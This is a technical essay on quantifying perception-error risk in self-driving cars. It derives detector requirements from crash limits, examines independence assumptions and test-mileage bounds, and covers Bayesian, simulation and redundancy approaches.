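A company can therefore divide its crash limit among left turns, stationary cars, crossing pedestrians and so on. The division should depend on where a missed detection does the most harm. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models a car's movements between road sections and finds that the same probability of perception failure reduces safety more in free driving than at intersections when speeds are high, and more at intersections when speeds are low.

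The sum is only as reliable as the list of patterns. To account for crashes outside the list, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from NHTSA's typology of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and would leave 0.6%. They acknowledge that this relies on data about human drivers. People seldom stop suddenly for an object that isn't there, so a list of human crashes is weakest for the crashes that only a network would cause. For each pattern, the company must also show, usually with a fault tree or simulated drives, that a crash cannot happen without one of the listed sequences.

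### From a sequence to a single frame

Dangerous sequences are rare, which makes their rate hard to measure directly. Salay and colleagues therefore divide each situation by viewing conditions V_j, such as rain, low light or an unusual paint colour. These change the chance of a miss but not the way the car drives:

P(M_i | S_i) = Σ_j P(V_j | S_i) · P(M_i | S_i, V_j)

Weather services can supply the frequency of rain, and sales data can supply the frequency of vehicle colours. But some conditions depend on the situation, such as poor visibility from rain, which is more common on slippery roads. Multiplying the overall frequencies of poor visibility and slippery roads would therefore understate how often they occur together.

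A detector is tested on single frames, while M_i describes a sequence, so the template needs a formula that links them. If a dangerous sequence consists of at least k misses in n frames, and the misses are independent with probability p each, the formula is the binomial sum

P(at least k misses in n) = Σ from l = k to n of C(n, l) · p^l · (1 − p)^(n−l)

where C(n, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames out of n. The probability p comes from a test. Testers collect N frames that belong to the situation and the viewing condition, and compute

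m = (frames that show the hazardous miss) / N

The paper prints this condition reversed, which would count the frames without the miss, but its results use the share shown here. A margin for sampling error then gives an upper bound,

p = m + 2.58 · √(m(1 − m) / N)

for 99% confidence. Salay and colleagues call m a risk-aware metric because it ignores every error that plays no part in the pattern. If the pattern concerns the car ahead, a frame in which the detector finds that car but misses two parked ones counts as a success.

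### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues calculate a number for one pattern. In their example, a self-driving car travels through a small city at up to 40 km/h and comes up behind a stationary car. It detects other vehicles with PointPillars, a published neural network for lidar data, at 10 frames a second. The test frames come from KITTI, a public collection of recordings made around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight.

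Normally the automated car starts braking 35 metres from the stationary car, slows at 2 m/s² and stops 4 metres short. This takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. If the detector loses the stationary car during this time, the automated car stops braking and later has to brake harder, but it can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s² in this example. In both calculation and simulation, the worst moment to lose the detection is 19.65 metres from the stationary car, when the automated car has slowed to about 8 m/s. If it then accelerates as hard as it can for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, which is almost exactly the distance it needs to stop at maximum braking.

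At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker keeps a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a dangerous interruption takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames out of the 55 in the approach. Salay and colleagues count any 14 misses as dangerous, consecutive or not, and assume that every such approach ends in a crash, which sets the last factor to 1.

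For exposure, they assume an intersection every 500 metres, each with a stationary car. The automated car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so one frame in 450 ends an approach to a stationary car, a rate of 0.0022. They separate out only one viewing condition, crowding, which they define as more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches, upper bound | 0.973 | 0.043 |
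| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured share of frames with that car missed | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate per frame | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Contribution to the risk per approach | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The shares in the first row add up to slightly more than one because each is an upper bound. The two contributions add up to 10⁻⁴ per approach, and multiplying by the exposure gives

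10⁻⁴ × 0.0022 × 1 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame

### What the bound means on the road

Salay and colleagues stop at this rate per frame, which is hard to judge. At 1.11 metres a frame, it equals one crash every 5,000 kilometres, or every 125 hours at 40 km/h, and it covers only one pattern and one kind of error.

The 5,000-kilometre figure gives an upper bound on the crash rate, the highest rate that the test frames and the assumptions cannot rule out. It does not come from driving that distance and counting crashes. The real rate could be far lower, or higher if an assumption is wrong.

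Crowded scenes supply 89% of the bound although they make up about 4% of the approaches. The detector missed the car ahead in three of 67 crowded frames, a slightly lower rate than in ordinary scenes. The bound is high because 67 frames are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the total bound would fall almost ninefold, to one crash per 44,000 kilometres, without any change to the network. The margin formula is also unreliable for so few misses. An exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit on the miss rate in crowded frames at about 0.15 instead of 0.11, which raises the total bound to roughly one crash per 300 kilometres.

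The larger problem is the assumption that misses are independent. The tracker drops a car only after nine misses in a row. If misses really were independent, at the rates in the table, a run of nine would occur in fewer than one approach in 100 million, and this kind of crash would hardly ever happen. Long runs come from something that lasts, such as an odd shape or a dark surface that returns little laser light, and they are what makes the pattern dangerous. In the extreme case, a car that the detector misses once stays missed for the whole approach. The chance of a dangerous sequence is then simply the miss rate per frame,

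0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 ≈ 0.07

which is about 700 times the published bound.

| Calculation for the same detector and test frames | Chance per approach | Equivalent distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Measured miss rates without a margin, independent misses | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 850,000 km |
| Published bound, independent misses | 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 km |
| Exact margin for the crowded frames, independent misses | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 300 km |
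| Published margins, each miss lasts the whole approach | 0.07 | 7 km |

Salay and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that independence suits "typical" cars, but that for an unusual car one miss probably means that all later detections fail too, so the two kinds need different formulas. More recent detectors also miss objects for long stretches. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) describe a detector using both lidar and cameras that missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for about 16 seconds. In another recording, the same detector missed the vehicle in front for 38 frames, or 19 seconds at two labelled frames a second. The researchers, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the University of Freiburg, chose these cases as illustrations, and they count a box more than two metres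 off as a miss. Even so, both misses last more than ten times as long as the 14 frames in the stopped-car example.

### Working backwards from a limit

Salay and colleagues intend the template to let a company either add up test results to see what crash rate they support, or start from a crash limit and derive what the detector must achieve. If a company accepts one collision with a stationary car per 10 million kilometres, and its vehicle approaches a stationary car every 500 metres, the limit is one failure in 20 million approaches.

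If misses are independent from frame to frame, the detector can miss the car in about 4% of frames and still meet the crash limit. The tested network misses it in 5.2%, so it nearly meets the limit. If misses last for the whole approach, the detector can miss only one car in 20 million, and the tested network's miss rate is about a million times too high. The same crash limit therefore leads to two requirements that differ by a factor of almost a million, and a company cannot tell from the miss rate alone which one applies.

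A more realistic formula mixes the two cases. Let u be the share of cars that the detector misses throughout the approach, and let Q(p) be the binomial sum for the others. Then

P(M | S) = u + (1 − u) · Q(p)

The published bound of 10⁻⁴ doubles if one car in 10,000 is invisible to the network, and rises elevenfold if one in 1,000 is. A test with 1,546 frames, many of which may show the same few cars, can't detect a share that small. The useful requirement is therefore a limit on lasting misses, like the one sketched for the bicycle case, and checking it requires recordings of whole approaches instead of separate images.

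The template eases one problem with ISO 26262, the loss of evidence after retraining. The patterns and exposures do not depend on the network's parameters, so engineers can rerun the test frames and recompute the bound automatically after each retraining. A change to the tracker is more serious because the figure of 14 frames depends on it.

### Two other ways of counting time

Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye framed the problem in terms of hours between failures. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calculates the collision rate by multiplying the rate of dangerous misses by the probability that a miss leads to a collision in the traffic at that moment. From drone recordings of German motorways, they estimate this probability at 19.9%, mostly from driving close behind a slower car. A target of one million hours between severe collisions then allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe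 misses an hour. For comparison, they calculate that human drivers on German motorways have an accident with serious or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours.

Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation forwards, from a detector's misses to the time between collisions. They used PointPillars, the same type of detector as in the stopped-car example. In 1.4 hours of recordings it made three severe misses, which together lasted 17 frames. The model counts each frame as a separate miss, which gives 0.4 hours between collisions. Counting three misses instead gives about 2.3 hours. They describe the frame-by-frame counting as a flaw to fix, and stress that the detector is an academic one and that they assumed every missed car was standing still. Their model also treats misses and dangerous traffic as unrelated, although heavy spray, for example, can both hide the car ahead and make its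 driver brake.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses ISCaP's stopped-car case with a camera detector, YOLOv5, and 10,000 varied street images. It describes the nine misses that the tracker tolerates and the five more that lead to a crash, but it skips the step from frames to sequences and multiplies the miss rate per frame, 0.23, directly by the exposure. The result, 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, equals about one crash every two kilometres. Including the missing step would help little, because at that miss rate the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is about 40% even if the misses are independent. The study's more useful result is a list of conditions, such as certain dark city streets at night, that it excludes from the operational design domain because the detector is unreliable there.

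### Errors with different costs

ISCaP scores a frame as hazardous or not. Kaul and colleagues instead ask how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. For a phantom object at distance R, with closing speed Δv and a reaction time t, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2 · (R − Δv · t))

They multiply the average deceleration a phantom would require by its duration to get a loss of speed. In one recording, a phantom stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. It never required hard braking but would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. For a missed object, they take the highest deceleration the car would have needed at any point during the miss.

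On two public data sets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. The measure's test for a possible collision ignores lanes, so roughly nine in ten of the missed cars that it rated critical on one data set were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for finding failures worth a closer look, "not safety certification". Unlike the ISCaP metric, it is not based on a crash limit.

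Their results also show why a requirement has to cover misses and phantoms together. On that data set, the detector with lidar and cameras produced 3,440 false car tracks and missed 3,865 cars, while a lidar-only system produced 36,239 false tracks and missed 3,252 cars. Part of the difference comes from using the same confidence threshold for detectors that calculate confidence differently.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found a much steeper trade-off. They allowed at most 1% of the boxes that the system accepts in a frame to be false, and met this limit by rejecting boxes on which four separately trained PointPillars networks disagreed or were uncertain. The thresholds that met the limit typically let through a third of the correct boxes or fewer, so the planner would receive no box for most of the cars that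 had been correctly detected.

Patel and Jung also tested whether a limit that holds in one viewing condition holds in another. A threshold chosen for nearby cars often failed for distant ones, and one chosen in clear weather often failed in rain, at a looser limit of 10%. But when the data were counted by recorded drive instead of by frame, there were too few to settle the question for any of their target limits. If the network meets its limit separately in rain and in clear weather, it also meets it for any mixture of the two, so the company does not need to know exactly how often it rains. Without those separate tests, a limit for the network is valid only for the mix of conditions in the test set.

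### Drivable area has no list to check

For a stationary car, testers can find the car in the true scene and check whether the network reported it. Drivable area has no set of objects to check in this way. The network labels every patch of ground, and the danger is that it labels a patch drivable when a kerb, a trench, a row of cones or a fallen pallet makes it undrivable.

The frame metric then has to measure errors on the ground that matters for a crash. One possible definition takes the strip the car would cover before it could stop, and counts a frame as a hazardous miss if the network wrongly labels a patch of that strip larger than a given size as drivable. The usual score, the share of ground labelled correctly, would barely reflect such errors. A strip 30 metres long and 2 metres wide contains 1,500 cells of 20 by 20 centimetres. A hole 40 centimetres square takes up four of them,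 so a network that labels the hole as drivable and everything else correctly still scores 99.7%.

The boxes of an object detector raise the same issue, since a planner may treat all the ground outside a box as free. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) point out that the standard measure of a box's accuracy, the area of overlap divided by the combined area, can give an unsafe box a higher score than a safe one. If a pedestrian is 50 centimetres wide, a box of the right height that cuts off 10 centimetres of the body scores 0.8, yet a planner without a safety margin could steer into the uncovered arm. A box of the same height that is a metre wide and contains the whole person is safe but scores only 0.5. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if its box fully contains the labelled one. To achieve this, they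 enlarge the width and height of every box by the largest factors that any training image needed, which are 1.9 and 1.2 in their illustration.

The counterpart for drivable area is to shrink it by a margin. But a car 2 metres wide in a lane 3 metres wide has only 50 centimetres to spare on each side, so a larger margin would stop it.

Cheng and colleagues also translated their argument into logic and checked it with a proof assistant. The proof succeeded only after they added a rule about containment and the assumption that the human label covers the pedestrian. Labels of drivable area need the same assumption, which is harder to satisfy there. If the labellers marked a lane behind cones as road, a network that sends the car into it passes the test.

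Exposure is also measured differently, as a share of driving time rather than a count of encounters, because the edge of the road is in every frame while a car reaches stationary vehicles a countable number of times. Salay and colleagues leave situations measured by duration to a later version of the template. Errors about the ground are also likely to last, since a wet kerb looks much the same from one frame to the next, which puts the result nearer to the last row of the table above than to the published bound.

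### One network from camera to steering

All these derivations need an output between the sensors and the planner that someone can compare with the true scene. An end-to-end system, which learns to drive directly from sensor data, may not have one. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two such designs. A monolithic design uses a single network to turn sensor input into driving commands. A modular design keeps parts for perception, prediction and planning, with explicit connections between them, but trains them together.

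The misperception rate is undefined for a monolithic network, because the network outputs no objects that could be right or wrong. The first factor of the ISCaP product still applies, since the automated car still meets a stationary car every 500 metres. The other two factors merge into the probability that the automated car crashes in that situation, which the company has to measure on whole approaches. By the rule of thumb that Patel and Jung use, showing that this probability is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 approaches without a crash, whereas the template reached a bound of that size with 1,546 frames.

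Defenders of end-to-end driving could fairly reply that those 1,546 frames were enough only because of the independence assumption. Testing the whole car's behaviour avoids that assumption and the guesses about the tracker and which errors matter. The reply is reasonable for the crash limit. But when the whole-vehicle test fails or cannot be made large enough, a network without intermediate outputs gives engineers no smaller quantity to measure and improve. Such a network also leaves investigators without the record that Japan asked about at the UN.

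A modular network still produces boxes or a map, but a limit on their errors no longer limits crashes in the same way, because joint training can teach the planner to use internal signals that never appear in the boxes. The planner may then brake for a pedestrian who has no box, or fail to brake for one who does. Kou and colleagues respond by extending systems-theoretic process analysis into the network. This method treats a system as a control loop and lists the commands that would be unsafe. They apply it to each internal module of a motorway driving function, and to data collection and training, and use the results to design monitors. This finds causes of unsafe commands that an analysis of the finished car would overlook, such as training scenes that leave out some kinds of motorway junction. It does not produce rates, so it can't determine how often a module may fail.

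Other researchers add an intermediate output to an end-to-end system. *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) feeds a map of risky space into an existing end-to-end planner. The planned paths collided with recorded road users in 0.33% of cases under one common scoring method and 0.08% under another, so the collision rate depends on the scoring convention. The planner receives the map in addition to its own information about objects and lanes, so a company could set a limit for the map's errors but would have to show separately that the planner responds to the map.

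Alternatively, the requirement can apply to the planned path instead of the scene. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives each speed the car could choose a collision score based on how close the path would bring the car to other road users in the recording. A gap of more than 1 metre counts as safe, a gap of less than 0.1 metres counts as a collision, and the score changes evenly in between. With two of the planners, the check looks one second ahead, which is 14 metres at 50 km/h. The braking distance in the bicycle case is 16 metres, so a path can pass the check when it is already too late to brake. The recorded road users do not react to the car, and the score ignores any that are not labelled. The score was developed for training a planner, and a safety case would need a check that looks further ahead.

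*When and How Severely* (2026) comes closest to a derived requirement for such systems. It adds noise to the sensor data of driving models that combine images, language and actions in one network, to see when the planned path deteriorates. It sets a separate noise limit for each driving scenario and one limit on the share of severe deviations across all of them. These correspond, respectively, to the ISO 21448 clauses on triggering conditions and acceptance criteria. A single noise limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them. The limits apply to behaviour, so they don't require a list of objects. However, they cover only one triggering condition, and neither the size of a deviation nor its severity band is a crash rate.

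Another option is to estimate crash rates from how close the car comes to others in ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues review studies that fit a statistical distribution to the smallest distances in driving data and extrapolate from near misses to collisions. In those studies, the method needed much less driving than counting crashes. It doesn't require access to the system's internals if it uses distances observable from outside the car, but the estimate depends heavily on the measure of closeness. Betschinske and colleagues find no method that fully replaces test driving.

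Someone still has to know where the other road users were, which in a recording takes human labels or a second detector with a limit on its own misses. If the manufacturer keeps a separate obstacle detector in the car that can brake when the end-to-end network does not, that detector needs such a limit too. The ISCaP calculation then applies to it, but the exposure is now the situations in which the main network has already failed. The manufacturer can't simply multiply the two miss rates, because low sun that blinds one camera network may also blind the other.

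## How much testing a low failure rate needs

A manufacturer that has set a limit on its detector's lasting misses must still show that the detector meets it. The direct way is to test the detector and count its failures, but confirming the low failure rates that matter in road safety takes so much driving that every practical method replaces some of the driving with an assumption.

### The zero-failure bound

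Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails in one trial, for example one approach to a stationary car. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes and no failure, engineers can rule out every value of p that would have made this result very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the largest value they can't rule out satisfies

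(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If a detector completes 1,000 approaches without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 3 approaches per 1,000. A single failure in those 1,000 approaches raises the bound to about 4.7 per 1,000. For 99.99% confidence with no failures, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate a factor of 9.2, which puts the bound at about 9.2 per 1,000.

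Confirming the previous section's limit for stationary cars, one failure in 20 million approaches, takes 60 million approaches without a failure. With one approach every 500 metres, the test cars have to drive 30 million kilometres. The crash limit it was derived from, one collision per 10 million kilometres, also takes 30 million kilometres to confirm. Translating a crash limit into a requirement on the network therefore doesn't shorten the test, although engineers can run a retrained network on the old recordings.

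For a rate per hour, the same formula gives the number of hours. Confirming 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures at ASIL D, would take 300 million hours, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. Even the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours. Hardware engineers avoid such a test by combining the known failure rates of individual parts, but a neural network has no such parts.

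### Millions of miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American traffic deaths. Crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate, to show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than the average driver.

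The result has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, so the required distance is 272 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover it. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. Winter months usually have lower rates, so the full year is the fairer benchmark. But in 2021, when the rate was 1.38, 217 million miles would have been enough.

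A car that is exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of passing this test, because it would cause about three deaths on average over the distance. A car ten times safer would still fail about one time in four. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% below that of human drivers takes more driving, about 5 billion miles by the RAND calculation, during which such a fleet would cause about 43 deaths.

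A safety case can support a claim about injuries after far fewer test miles than a claim about deaths. The 2013 rate was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. Neither claim meets the stricter standard of the competent and careful driver, whose rate is less well known.

Testing perception on recorded images adds the cost of labelling them. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated this cost for Germany. Their most favourable case assumes one labelled frame every 10 metres, a car ten times safer than human drivers, and half of the acceptable risk reserved for perception. Testing would then need 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which would have cost about €1.2 trillion at the German minimum wage, a third of the country's economic output in 2019. Automatic labelling is much cheaper, but the labels come from another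 network, which also misses objects.

### Fewer trials than frames

The bound assumes independent trials, but consecutive video frames are strongly correlated. Suppose a test set has 100,000 frames showing 1,000 different pedestrians, 100 frames each, and the detector finds the pedestrian in every frame. If each frame were an independent trial, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 3 in 100,000. If a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame tends to miss them in the others, the set contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit is 3 in 1,000.

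Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that the correlation is probably high within one metre of driving and mostly gone after ten. They call this an assumption, and it's too optimistic for misses that last a whole approach, like those in the stopped-car example, or for a detector with a weakness in fog, which may fail for an hour.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, represent the problem with a second unknown, the probability that the system fails again immediately after a failure. If that probability is high, failures come in long runs, and a log without failures contains fewer real opportunities to fail than its length suggests. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, report a belief that dependence between trials matters little when failures are rare or absent,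 but call for further studies. This may be true if a trial is a whole encounter with a pedestrian, but for single frames the example above shows a hundredfold difference.

Counting failures also requires deciding what happened in each case. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log may record four wrong decisions in 50,000 without recording whether the monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake. The paper shows that claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. To sort the errors, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary.

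### Why rare cases dominate

Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 wears a large rain cape and the detector always misses such people. A test with 100,000 randomly chosen pedestrians has a 37% chance of including no one in a cape. If it includes one, engineers can add capes to the training data, but this may barely change the overall risk.

If a network always misses 1,000 unusual kinds of pedestrian, each making up one in a million encounters, its miss rate from those kinds is 1 in 1,000 encounters. A test of 100,000 encounters will include about 95 of the kinds. If engineers fix all 95 perfectly, the miss rate falls only from 1 to about 0.9 in 1,000, yet the network can then pass the same test without a failure.

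The average miss rate can therefore stay high after many improvements. Passing tests for each known condition also gives a manufacturer only limited evidence, because those conditions don't include the 905 kinds that never appeared in the test.

### Counting evidence from before the road test

The zero-failure bound ignores evidence from a car's development. Bayesian inference can use that evidence. The assessor states a "prior" distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the road test, and updates it with the test results. But when failures are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete distribution.

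Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks the assessor for less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence in the final claim. If the claim is that the rate is no higher than p, and the cars have driven n miles without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

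C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the paper's example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundred times lower. The table shows the distance for 95% confidence. The results for 10% and 90% come from the paper, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
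| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

A company that starts with 90% confidence needs a quarter of the RAND distance, or 69 million miles, and one that starts with 95% needs no driving. Such an argument therefore depends mostly on the prior, and an assessor should examine the reasons for the 90% at least as closely as the miles driven.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on safety channels that contain no machine learning and are simple enough to verify. This can work for the software that stops the car. It works less well for perception, because programmed detectors have the problem with phantom obstacles described earlier. The framework by Zhao, Banks and colleagues bases the prior for a neural network on how engineers built, trained and checked the network. They point out that current verification methods support low-level claims,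 such as stable output under small changes to one image, but cannot justify a claim about the whole system.

The method is also more sensitive to a failure than the classical calculation. With 90% prior confidence, one death raises its requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement rises from 275 million to about 435 million. After a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a good car would be almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a single death is strong evidence that the car isn't good. That floor is also an assumption, and if the assessor sets it at one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement falls to about 920 million.

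### Whether old miles count after an update

A fleet that receives a retrained network every month never drives 69 million miles with the same software. Strictly, the mileage counted toward the zero-failure bound restarts at zero with each update. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence still counts, given the assessor's stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

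They assume that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. This is because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city that the assessor believes to be no more difficult.

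A safety case must therefore explain how the company can be 99% sure that an update did no harm. Running both versions of a detector on the same recordings will usually miss a new weakness that affects one encounter in a million.

A company can also make a more modest claim that covers only a limited period ahead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes work by Bishop and others on staged deployment, in which failure-free operation supports such a claim. A small fleet may then drive for a few months and collect evidence to support the next stage. This limits the harm from an early mistake, but the company must accept some risk before it has shown the final failure rate. The approach also assumes that conditions in the next stage resemble those in the last.

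### Simulating rare events more often than they happen

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations frequent in a simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let f(s) be the probability of scenario s on the road, g(s) its probability in the simulation, and h(s) the chance that it ends in a collision. The collision probability is

P = Σ f(s)·h(s) = Σ g(s)·[f(s)/g(s)]·h(s)

Engineers draw scenarios according to g and multiply each collision by the weight f(s)/g(s).

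Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 a person steps out from behind a van just ahead of the car, and that the car hits one in 100 of these people. The probability of a collision is then one in a million per encounter. Engineers would need 100 million ordinary simulations to see 100 collisions, which gives an estimate accurate to about 10%. If a person steps out from behind a van in every simulation, they need only 10,000 simulations to get the same answer, with each collision counted as 1/10,000 of a collision.

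The saving depends on engineers knowing where the failures are. If the car also hits everyone wearing a rain cape, and one person in 100,000 wears one, the true rate is 11 times the estimate. Reserving 1% of the simulations for ordinary encounters hardly helps, because those 100 runs have only a 0.1% chance of including a cape. Importance sampling therefore gives precise figures for known hazardous scenarios (Area 2 of ISO 21448) but very little information about unknown ones. Engineers also need to know how often each scenario occurs on real roads, and the simulator has to reproduce the real sensors' errors.

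In simulations of its motorway traffic-jam system, which drives at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road, BMW modelled sensor errors instead of generating camera images. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how engineers measure the sensors' errors in tests, fit statistical models to them, and add random errors from these models to the simulator's true scene. With a simplified model of the car, millions of runs then take little computing time. Runs with the real software are much slower, so the paper recommends importance sampling or similar methods for them.

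One illustrative example used 100,000 simulated encounters with a vehicle partly blocking the lane. The probability of an injury in the higher two of three severity levels was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, this gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour, about ten times the risk budget, so the design had to change. The margin of error was about 20%, but this covers only the randomness of the simulation. If the sensor tests missed a type of failure, the result is wrong by an unknown amount.

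The models must also keep the link between poor visibility in rain and slippery roads. Werling and colleagues point out that a simulation can underestimate the risk if it samples the two independently.

### Two channels and their common causes

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed the most. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one person in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Engineers could then confirm each channel's rate with a few thousand encounters, whereas confirming the combined rate directly would take 3 million.

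Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses have a common cause that defeats both. With p for the miss rate of one channel and β for the common share, the chance that both miss is

P(both) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

which here is 10⁻⁴ + 8 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 10,000. The common causes make the pair a hundred times worse than the independent calculation suggests, and improving the independent part further would change almost nothing.

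Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the correlation ρ between the channels' errors, with P(both) ≈ ρp + p². In their most favourable case, two independent networks would reduce the number of labelled frames needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. With a correlation of only 0.01, about 37 billion would still be needed.

A company could try to measure the common share by collecting cases where the camera misses someone and checking whether the lidar missed them too. If it finds 300 camera misses and the lidar detected the person each time, the common share is below 1%, by the zero-failure bound. Finding that many misses takes 300,000 encounters. To support the full claim of one joint miss in a million, the company has to show that the share is below 0.1%. That takes 3,000 camera misses and therefore 3 million encounters, the same number that a direct test of the pair would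 need. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise derive that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

A common cause can make both channels miss the same person without breaking either sensor. Suppose that heavy rain falls 1% of the time and that each channel misses 5% of people in heavy rain but only 0.05% otherwise. Each channel's overall miss rate is then about one in 1,000. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss the same person about 25 times in a million, compared with once in a million if the misses were independent overall. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the test data by such causes, which corrects most of this error if engineers know the cause. They add that the parameters of general models for dependent failures are hard to estimate because the failures are rare.

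Their framework also includes an example in which a car with three sensors brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively, which gives an estimated failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the complete system. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If some circumstance blinds two of them once in 10,000 encounters, the real probability is ten times higher, and the 1,000 tests have only a 10% chance of including that circumstance.

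### How far sensors fail together

The available measurements suggest that camera and lidar detectors fail under somewhat different conditions. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that camera detectors depended more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, while lidar detectors depended more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes. A camera may therefore miss a distant walking pedestrian that lidar detects, but a distant pedestrian who is standing still is difficult for both.

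*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) relates disagreements between two detectors on individual objects to the objects' attributes. Disagreements are useful because a fleet can find many of them automatically, such as when one channel reports a person and the other doesn't. When both channels miss the person, the log contains no sign of it, so finding the cases that matter most for redundancy requires labels or some other record of the true scene.

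Researchers have tried to do without that record. Berk (2018) outlined a statistical method that estimates each sensor's error rate from the redundancy between sensors, but left the dependence between their errors to future work. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of estimate on Waymo data in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*. Their estimates could come close to the sensors' true reliability, but were not robust to changes in the method's settings, which makes them too fragile to support a safety case.

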